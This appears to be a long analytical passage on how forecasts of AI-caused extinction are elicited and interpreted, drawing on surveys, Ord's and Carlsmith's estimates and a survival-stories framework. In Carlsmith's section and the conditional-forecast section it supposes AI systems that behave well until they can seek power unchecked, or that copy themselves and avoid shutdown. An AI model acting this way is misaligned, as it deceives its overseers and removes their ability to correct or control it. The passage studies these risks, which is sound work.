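Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about some of the same risks. Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute, says they came largely from the UK and the US. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts, which were 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that he first wondered what the tournament had added if people recruited online gave much the same answers.

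The institute then went back to the same group and asked in a different way. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands tails.
- 1 in 300,000: a person dies from lightning at some point in their life.
- 1 in 10,000,000: a random newborn becomes US president.

Respondents then filled in a value for X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of each risk. The medians collapsed.

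| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Percentage answer ÷ odds answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Retellings sometimes mix up the two rows and compare the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI, which doubles the apparent drop. The correct comparison is between 5% and 1 in 15 million. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance that everyone dies means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

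The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes changed little, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. Although dividing medians is a rough method, it suggests that the graduates had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, but not of how large any of the dangers are.

### Two changes at once

The second survey changed both the answer format and the information respondents had just read, so its results can't show which change mattered more.

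| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Not asked |
| 1-in-X odds | Not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The order may also have mattered, because everyone answered in percentages first. People asked the same question again, this time with a list of very rare events, might reasonably suspect that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) disagreed about whether the format or the examples probably had more effect on people's answers. One expected the format to matter even with minimal examples, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another thought the examples accounted for most of the effect, and proposed an experiment that would help separate the two. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such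 as death by lightning (0.0003%), while the other would see odds for ordinary events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

The institute removed the least likely examples from the list and asked members of the public again, and several respondents simply chose the lowest number that was left. Karger thought these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to convey that the risk is very low. If they were using the list as a scale from likely to unlikely, an answer of 1 in 15 million shows only that they rank extinction among the least likely events listed, not that they believe the number.

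### Where a figure like 5% could come from

A habit of answering in whole percentages may have shaped some of the answers for 2100, but it can't explain the drop by itself. Rounding would turn 1 in 15 million into 0%, not 5%. The graduates were also willing to use decimals when asked for a percentage, giving a median of 0.001% for extinction caused by AI by 2030.

Anchoring, the tendency for an answer to stay close to a number that someone has recently seen or has in mind, could affect answers in both surveys. A list that includes 1 in 10 million pulls answers down. A request for a percentage may pull them up, because most percentages in daily life lie between 1 and 99. On this account, a respondent starts with a judgment like "extremely unlikely but not impossible" and looks for a number that seems right in the format provided, which might be 5% when giving a percentage and one in several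 million when giving odds.

People also have a poor sense of small quantities in general. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, used YouGov polling data on what share of the population people think belongs to various groups. The median guess for transgender people was 12%, and the mean 21%, when the true figure was about 1%. Prejudice or news coverage might explain that overestimate, but the median guess for households with incomes over $500,000 was 19%, and the true figure there was also about 1%. If people overestimate a share of 1% by a factor of 12 or 19, they may well do the same with a probability, though even a factor of 19 is far smaller than 750,000.

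Karger's favourite example was an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalled it, Khan called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and, when pressed for a number, said maybe 15%. Many people who consider themselves alarmed give lower estimates.

The format also affects how risky a given number feels. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting risks, reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than "5 in 100". Someone who wants to express a small worry might therefore accept 5% but reject 1 in 20 as too alarming and choose a larger denominator. The review recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which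 the second survey asked respondents to do.

### Whether expert estimates have the same problem

The graduates' first answers resembled the experts', so their second answers cast doubt on the experts' answers too. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the whole team, but the effect had probably been smaller in the tournament itself. Most of the experts had already thought about the subject and held settled views, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

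Another commenter agreed that the effect would be smaller but pointed out that it could still be large. If switching to odds divided the experts' estimates by 10,000 and the superforecasters' by 1,000, both reductions would be far smaller than the public's. But the experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. The eightfold disagreement between the two groups would nearly disappear. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on either group.

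The percentage format evidently didn't stop tournament participants from giving very low probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million. AI experts' answers about near-term extinction ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The meaning of the lowest answers is less clear, because nobody has the evidence to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 billion from one of 1 in 100 million.

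The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%, which may also have influenced the experts. The blogger titotal, a sceptic about existential risk, suspected that the experts were reluctant to give estimates far from 5%, and that the superforecasters were better at resisting this influence and noticed that most of the figures came from people connected with effective altruism.

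The forecasts give this only mixed support. In private, before any discussion, the AI experts gave a median of 6% for extinction by 2100, close to the cluster, but by the end they had moved to 3%. The superforecasters started at 0.5% and finished at 0.38%, so any pull the list had on them towards 5% was weak. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, thought the list had acted as a ceiling because others took the estimates of around 10% as the pessimists' view and didn't want to look even crazier. If so, the list lowered some answers. All the participants had the same background material, so their forecasts can't show what they would have said without it.

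The reply about settled views doesn't solve the problem either, because an expert who had read several estimates of 5% in previous years could already have a firm opinion anchored on them.

### The objection applied to AI Impacts

The objection applies more strongly to the AI Impacts surveys, because their respondents answered quickly and most had thought little about the subject. Very small answers are especially awkward to give on the question with five outcomes. Someone who gives the worst outcome a one-in-a-million chance has to type 0.0001% for it and make the other four add up to 99.9999%.

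Katja Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. This addresses careless rounding but not anchoring. AI Impacts gives other reasons for doubt. If 5% means a minuscule chance, the many answers of 10% or 50% are hard to interpret. When Grace wrote, in October 2025, she knew of only one study that had observed the effect. Even if other studies confirmed it, they would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. If exposure to other rare events lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give lower figures than their colleagues. They give similar or somewhat higher ones, though people who already fear AI also have more reason to think about it.

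The argument about larger answers is the most useful because it can be roughly tested. In the worst case, everyone who answered below 10% on the broadest extinction question from 2023 really meant zero. They made up 53% of respondents, so the median would fall from 5% to zero. The mean would fall by less than 0.53 × 10, or 5.3 percentage points, and would stay above 10.9%. On the loss-of-control version, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so even the median would stay at 10%. The objection could therefore reduce the survey's most quoted statistic to zero, but it would still leave a large group of worried researchers unless those who answered 10%, 20% or 50% also meant a tiny probability. That seems unlikely for most of them, though Khan gave an answer of 15% and meant it to be reassuring.

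Published margins of error don't capture any of this. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that, for the tournament's forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Those intervals describe how much the median might change if a different sample of people answered the same question. Another commenter suspected that rounding had narrowed the intervals further, because a median moves little when many people choose the same round number.

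### Better ways to ask

Researchers can't check forecasts of extinction, but they can test how well people estimate rare events whose frequency is known. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000.

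Here the example raised the estimate at least 14-fold and brought it closer to the truth, so examples don't always push answers down. They may help people put a number of the right size on a judgement they can already make, such as "more likely than lightning". But Rodriguez knew something about stings and allergies. The graduates had no similar knowledge for comparing the likelihood of human extinction with that of lightning, so the example may only have given them a number to stay close to.

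Karger was also working on a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. Among the few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers about rare events than others, though Karger warned that the result might not hold up. He also suggested that the two kinds of question might be connected by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person in fifty years' time, since past frequencies help answer that question but don't settle it.

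Earlier work with medical specialists shows that the format of a question matters even when the people answering are experts. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project that needed thousands of probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. When the doctors marked their answers on a line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks in a way that looked pleasing. They found it very hard to picture one hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Questions based on lotteries took too long and often described situations that the doctors could barely imagine. Forecasters asked to picture a hundred planets like ours, and to count those where AI kills everyone, are in a worse position because the doctors had at least seen some patients.

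*Effective communication of risk and uncertainty with non experts*, a set of slides from the University of Massachusetts' medical school, notes that experts and highly numerate people handle percentages better because they can convert them into frequencies. But even they tend not to distinguish well between chances such as 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 7 million.

One suggestion to the institute was to have respondents first choose a range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down. Another was to show them what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction through any biological cause and 0.8% for extinction through natural pandemics would learn that they attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then revise either figure. This would catch inconsistent answers, but not consistent answers that are wrong, even by a factor of a thousand.

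### A vote share reported as a probability

Some percentages that look like probabilities of a future event are answers to a different question. *Introducing LEAP* (November 2025), the institute's announcement of its expert panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The white paper by Murphy and colleagues also presented the 23% as a chance. In the survey, however, the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching" what had happened.

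A commenter on the announcement compared this to an election. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote is compatible with a 70%, 80% or 90% chance that he wins the election, but not with a 55% chance.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference with invented numbers, and a simplified version shows the size of the problem. Let $p$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that the expert expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and $b$ the share that will choose it anyway if progress isn't. The expected vote share is then

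$$v = p\,a + (1 - p)\,b.$$

An expert with $p$ = 23%, $a$ = 90% and $b$ = 20% should predict a vote share of about 36%. With the same $a$ and $b$, a predicted share of 23% implies $p$ is only about 4%. If the expert expects 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and nobody to report it falsely, the same 23% implies $p$ is about 38%. The survey didn't ask for $a$ or $b$, so readers can't infer what the expert believes about AI from the vote share alone.

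The formula also works only if respondents understood the task. The expected share is the best answer only because the scoring rule penalised the square of the error. If the rule had penalised the size of the error instead, the expert in the first example should have answered 20%. Few people would work that out during a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster admitted to having treated it as a request for a probability, and titotal thought many others had probably done the same. If so, the 23% is a mixture of probabilities and vote shares.

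The institute asked about the panel's votes because anyone can count them, which makes it possible to score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Karger also argued that the method separates a stubborn person's opinion from their forecast of what other experts will conclude, but it doesn't do so completely. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel's judgment, or from someone who thinks half of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens.

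By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the white paper and the announcement. The white paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake didn't greatly affect the paper's results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. titotal accepted that it didn't undermine the rest of the work, but noted that only a handful of the survey's 18 questions were broadly about AI progress. The suggested remedy was to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, and to add a separate question about the panel's votes for scoring.

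The distinction also affects estimates of catastrophe. In the panel's 2026 survey, experts gave a median probability of 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid. That scenario's contribution to the overall risk is the 10% multiplied by the probability of rapid progress. If that probability is 23%, the contribution is 2.3 percentage points. The vote share is just as compatible with probabilities of 4% and 38%, which would contribute 0.4 and 3.8 points respectively.

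## Time horizons and conditions

A forecaster who gives a low probability of catastrophe by 2100 may think that AI is safe or that the danger will come later. The tournament's questions stopped at 2100, so its results couldn't show which view a forecaster held. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and one of its surveys covered the next thousand years.

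### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

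The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps annual world economic output below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or the population below 1 million for at least a million years. This narrow definition excludes an AI takeover that leaves a few million people alive in a booming economy, even if humans never regain control.

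Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some participants changed their estimates because they had reconsidered the definition. One sceptic raised their estimate partly after noticing that a disaster before 2100 would count if it made extinction in 2120 or 2220 nearly certain. They later lowered it somewhat, partly because they worked out that an economy small enough to meet the definition would mean the death of at least 85% of people. The most worried participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that leave humans alive, a change that did not make their view of AI much more optimistic.

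### What the thousand-year question counted

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked everyone about a wider range of outcomes, six of which counted as bad. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

| Median probability by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
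| Powerful AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that nobody intended, for example by accident | 3% | 0.01% |
| Powerful AI, or people using it, cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI but without people directing it | 1% | 2.5% |
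| Any of the six (a separate question) | 35% | 7.6% |

In the two well-being outcomes, the population is still at least half its 2023 size. Well-being is measured by the median country's score in the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how highly their people rate their own lives. Every country counts equally, so China has no more weight than Malta. For 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, with a score of 5.684.

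Only the extinction outcomes have to be permanent. A surveillance state that made most countries miserable for thirty years and then fell would count as doom, although Bostrom would class it as endurable. The population outcome has no five-year limit, so a slow decline caused by AI would also count. A permanent loss of control would not count if people lived comfortably.

The two groups were mostly worried about different things. The sceptics' medians add up to 6.5% for the two well-being outcomes and 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction. The concerned group's medians add up to 3% and 15.5%.

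### Separating the outcome from the horizon

The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of the six outcomes would happen by 3023, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) described this as even some sceptics seeing "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". That description is fair, but the sceptics' 0.12% and 30% estimates differ in both outcome and time horizon. Comparing each with the estimate for the six outcomes by 2100 separates the effects of the two changes.

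| | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

Broadening the outcome multiplies the sceptics' estimate by about 63, adding 7.5 percentage points. Extending the horizon then multiplies it by about 4, which adds another 22.4 points. The effect on the disagreement between the groups also depends on the measure. The ratio between their estimates shrinks mainly because of the broader outcome, but the gap in percentage points grows with the broader outcome and narrows only with the longer horizon.

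This split also depends on changing the outcome first. The researchers didn't ask about existential catastrophe in the narrow sense by 3023, so nobody can do the calculation in the other order. They also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1% and 32%, so whether a few people survive explains little of the disagreement.

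Could the horizon alone have taken the sceptics from 0.12% to 30%? Suppose the risk is the same every year. If $h$ is the yearly risk, a 30% chance over 1,000 years means that $(1-h)^{1000} = 0.7$, and the chance over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 is

$$1 - (1-h)^{77} = 1 - 0.7^{77/1000} \approx 2.7\%.$$

That is more than twenty times 0.12%. For the same outcome, the longer horizon could explain the gap only if the sceptics expected the yearly risk to be about 25 times as high after 2100 as before it. This is conceivable. One sceptic, whom the researchers call James, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it takes time to build a superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time after that for it to kill everybody.

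But the sceptics put the chance of the six outcomes by 2100 at 7.6%, nearly three times the 2.7% that a constant risk would give. On that broader definition, they expect this century to be more dangerous than the average century of the next ten. So their 30% doesn't show that they expect the risk of extinction to climb steeply after 2100. They may expect that, but broadening the definition was enough to raise their estimate above 2.7%, even with the horizon still at 2100.

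The researchers also asked when the bad outcomes would happen. The yearly figures below are calculated from the medians, on the assumption that none of the six outcomes has happened before the period begins.

| Period | Concerned | Per year | Sceptics | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |
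| None by 3023 | 60% | | 70% | |

The concerned group expects a dangerous century and little risk afterwards, while the sceptics expect the risk to persist. If humanity reaches 2100 without any of the six outcomes, the sceptics' medians imply about a 24% chance of a bad outcome by 3023, compared with about 8% for the concerned group.

The headline figures of 30% and 40% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding up the three periods gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the sceptics, so the remaining ten-point gap shrinks to 0.6 points. The two methods give different results because medians of several answers don't have to add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do.

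The agreement is less impressive than it looks because of how the researchers recruited participants. They chose the sceptics because of their low answers about extinction by 2100 and the concerned participants because they were likely to give high ones, so the two groups were bound to disagree more on that question than on most others. The researchers also didn't ask which of the six outcomes people expected after 2100. If the sceptics expect a similar mix of outcomes in later centuries as in this one, most of their 30% is the probability of misery rather than death, and the two groups gave similar totals while expecting different outcomes.

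### When AI displaces humans

Participants in the same survey gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and was at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

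Those dates are 405 years apart mainly because the sceptics expected a long delay between AI becoming good at mental work and AI gaining power. Both groups thought it very likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to use the technology widely or find it too expensive. They gave that last possibility a 20.4% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%. Even so, three and a half centuries is a long delay, and the Forecasting Research Institute listed the sceptics' reasons for it among the questions that needed more research.

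A date of 2450 is consistent with a low estimate for 2100, because someone who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 has little reason to expect AI to wipe them out this century, except as a weapon or by accident. But the dates aren't forecasts of doom, because people might hand over power willingly and benefit from doing so. Some participants said they didn't necessarily regard displacement as bad.

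### Adding a condition

If D is the catastrophe and A is a condition, such as the arrival of human-level AI, the law of total probability connects the conditional estimate with the overall one:

$$P(D) = P(A)\,P(D \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(D \mid \text{not } A).$$

The overall probability of a catastrophe is the average of its probability if a condition is met and its probability if it isn't, weighted by how likely each case is. For example, a concerned participant under the alias Yael put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 30.5% if evaluators find by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and at 19.4% if they don't find this. Yael thought the finding 31.5% likely, so the overall figure was 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%.

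Rosenberg and colleagues used the formula to check for contradictions. If P(A) × P(D | A) is greater than P(D), the probability of D if A does not happen would have to be negative, which is impossible. They asked people who had given such answers to revise them, and only six of 647 sets of forecasts stayed contradictory or went unrevised.

Forecasters can disagree even about whether a condition makes catastrophe more or less likely. In one study, researchers asked participants to suppose that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four saw no difference. Growth that fast would mean very powerful AI, but it might also mean that people had learned to control it.

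### The tournament's conditional forecasts

The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction, but the institute asked some in a later survey, between November 2022 and February 2023. Participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Hadshar reports the extinction estimates and, in a companion post also written with the institute, the estimates of how likely AGI is by 2070.

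| Median | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the top row cover only the people who answered the later survey, so they are lower than the tournament's published 0.38% and 3%.

A newspaper could report the superforecasters' p(doom) as 0.225%, 1% or 3%, and the largest of these is 13 times the smallest. To see whether they fit together, put the medians into the formula. With $x$ for the probability of extinction if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070,

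$$0.225\% = 0.13 \times 1\% + 0.87\,x,$$

which makes $x$ about 0.11%. The 13% of futures with early AGI would then contain 58% of the risk. For the experts, $x$ is 1% and the share is 60%. The groups differ a great deal over how dangerous AI is, but they attribute a similar part of the danger to AGI that arrives by 2070.

The 2100 deadline explains part of the rise from 0.225% to 1%, because AGI that arrives by 2070 has at least thirty years to cause extinction before then, while AGI that arrives in 2095 has five. Extending the deadline to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate but adds only one percentage point to the experts'. The sceptics and the concerned group show the same pattern, but this isn't independent confirmation, because all the sceptics had taken part in the tournament.

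The definition of AGI matters as much as the date. In the tournament itself, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that by 2050 Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The table's figure is only 13%, even though its date is 2070, presumably because replacing all human labour is a harder test than persuading Bostrom. Fewer people also answered the Bostrom question. Suppose the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of passing Bostrom's test by 2070. Multiplying that by the 1% conditional estimate would give 0.4%, which is more than the total risk of 0.225%. The figures would contradict each other because the 40% and the 1% refer to different kinds of AGI.

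The definition of extinction also changed. The later survey asked for "the probability of human extinction", given AGI. It left out the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people and didn't mention AI as the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters had put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, so a respondent who took the later wording literally could have answered 1% without thinking AGI added any danger. Most respondents probably assumed the question was about AI, but if some didn't, the increase from 0.225% to 1% overstates the effect of the AGI condition.

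Even with identical definitions, medians need not obey the formula. Take three invented forecasters who all think that extinction is impossible without AGI:

| | AGI | Extinction, given AGI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Tom | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Wanda | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Each row is consistent, but multiplying the medians gives 5%, five times the true median. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) warns that averages can mislead in a similar way in its own diagram of how experts would update. The 0.11% and the 58% above are therefore only rough guides to what the superforecasters believed. It would be better to solve the formula for each person and take the median of the results.

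## What human response is assumed

An estimate can depend on assumptions about what people will do, as well as about technology. An all-things-considered estimate accounts for the preventive efforts the forecaster expects. A business-as-usual estimate assumes that prevention stays at some baseline, such as today's level or none at all. The same person can give both estimates, and in the clearest published cases the business-as-usual figure is two or three times the all-things-considered one.

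### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10. He put the chance from all existential risks combined at 1 in 6.

In his estimates, Ord assumed that humanity would make substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. He wrote that the estimates would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed that concern and resources stayed the same. He left those higher figures out because he thought they would overstate the actual chance of a catastrophe. He wrote that humanity was perhaps heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but would remove one before pulling the trigger, and might even remove the other if it really tried. Two bullets would make the total risk under business as usual about 1 in 3.

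This assumption is easy to miss. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord gives 1 in 6 as the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years", without saying in that sentence that the figure already assumes humanity will act to reduce the risk.

The two bullets represent all risks together, so they don't give a business-as-usual figure for AI. That figure should be at least 1 in 10, unless the response backfires, and at most 1 in 3, the total for all risks. If the response halves every risk, the figure for AI is 1 in 5. Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the book, found that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

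In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord said that none of his figures had moved very far. He described a mixed picture for AI, in which the move from game-playing agents to language models had good and bad effects, the race between the largest technology companies was bad, and governments' new interest in AI was good. Racing and governance are human responses, so the estimate can stay at 1 in 10 even when what people are doing changes a lot.

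The same talk uses climate change to distinguish two reasons why a risk estimate might fall. People had cut emissions below the business-as-usual path, which lowered the risk. Scientists had also found that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon was less likely than they had feared, so the risk had been lower all along. Only the discovery about warming should lower a business-as-usual estimate, but both should lower an all-things-considered one.

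Ord had assumed that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. In the Covid pandemic, he said, this unity lasted a few months before people split along the usual political and national lines. Experts had expected governments to overspend on preparing for the next pandemic and then lose interest, but Ord thought that even the overspending never happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

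Ord included his forecast of humanity's response in a single number, while Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spread his over several steps of an argument, so readers can see at least some of it. The argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Each percentage assumes that the statements in the rows above it are true.

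| By 2070 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
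| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. With low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%.

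The product of the first four rows, about 14%, is not comparable to the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100, though listing the two together would suggest agreement. Carlsmith's 14% is for a trillion dollars of damage, roughly what six Hurricane Katrinas would cost, while the experts' figure is for the death of more than 10% of humanity. AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage by stealing money or seizing infrastructure, without killing anybody. A closer match to Carlsmith's figure is the expert panel's 2026 question about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, though that question has a much lower threshold and counts every kind of harm from AI.

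Carlsmith accounts for human response at three steps of his estimate. When he estimates whether safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, he allows for regulation, liability and public backlash, which make people less tempted to deploy a doubtful system. His 35% chance of avoiding the trillion dollars of damage comes partly from "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people in time, so the damage happens only if people fail to respond adequately to those warnings. His 60% chance that the damage stops short of disempowerment includes the possibility that the world finally responds effectively.

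He describes how a serious failure might lead to correction, with companies recalling products, governments passing laws, and countries perhaps even agreeing on bans that had seemed out of the question. High-profile nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in this way. But correction could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from its failures, or if careful developers lose out to careless ones. AI systems might also behave well for years after deployment and seek power only when nobody can stop them.

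To see how much the response matters, suppose that nobody learns from warnings or tries to contain the damage, and that the 65% and the 40% in the fourth and fifth rows both become 90%. The two 90s are invented, but they change the total to

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 16\%,$$

about three times Carlsmith's figure, with no change in what he believes about the technology.

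His revision to over 10% can't be broken down this way, because the note gives only the new total. The estimate would rise from 5% to about 10% if he doubled either the chance that safe systems are much harder to build or the chance that a trillion-dollar failure grows into disempowerment. The first change would mean he had become more pessimistic about engineering, while the second might mean he had lost faith in governments.

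### The trouble with multiplying

In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter suspected that splitting the question into premises leads to a "multiple stage fallacy", in which people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so every added premise lowers the total. Carlsmith replied that leaving out the steps can hide how many things have to happen. Another commenter said that forecasters often overestimate the chance that anything happens, and that splitting the question up tends to correct this.

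Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, since he deliberately kept his answers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Estimates are harder to make when several steps depend on human competence. If people have ignored warnings until the damage passes a trillion dollars, they probably don't respond well to disasters. The chance that they also fail to contain the damage should therefore be higher than in a world picked at random. Carlsmith warned that people may not adjust enough for what the earlier premises imply.

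One reviewer of the report reached a figure above 77%, using 85% for the technology arriving in time and 95% for each of two later premises. This reviewer expected civilisation to respond incompetently and to waste any warnings it got. Such a civilisation could fail at alignment even if alignment were not especially hard. Much of the gap between 5% and 77% therefore comes from disagreement about how people would respond.

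The reviewer also thought that survival, rather than disaster, required many things to go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises the related complaint that Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, when he could have asked whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Humanity can get through to 2070 without a disaster by luck, but reaching lasting safety presumably takes deliberate work.

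### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from the ways humanity might survive, of which they consider four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
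- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy humanity.

Doom happens only if all four fail. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the chances that each one works, given that those before it have failed, then

$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4).$$

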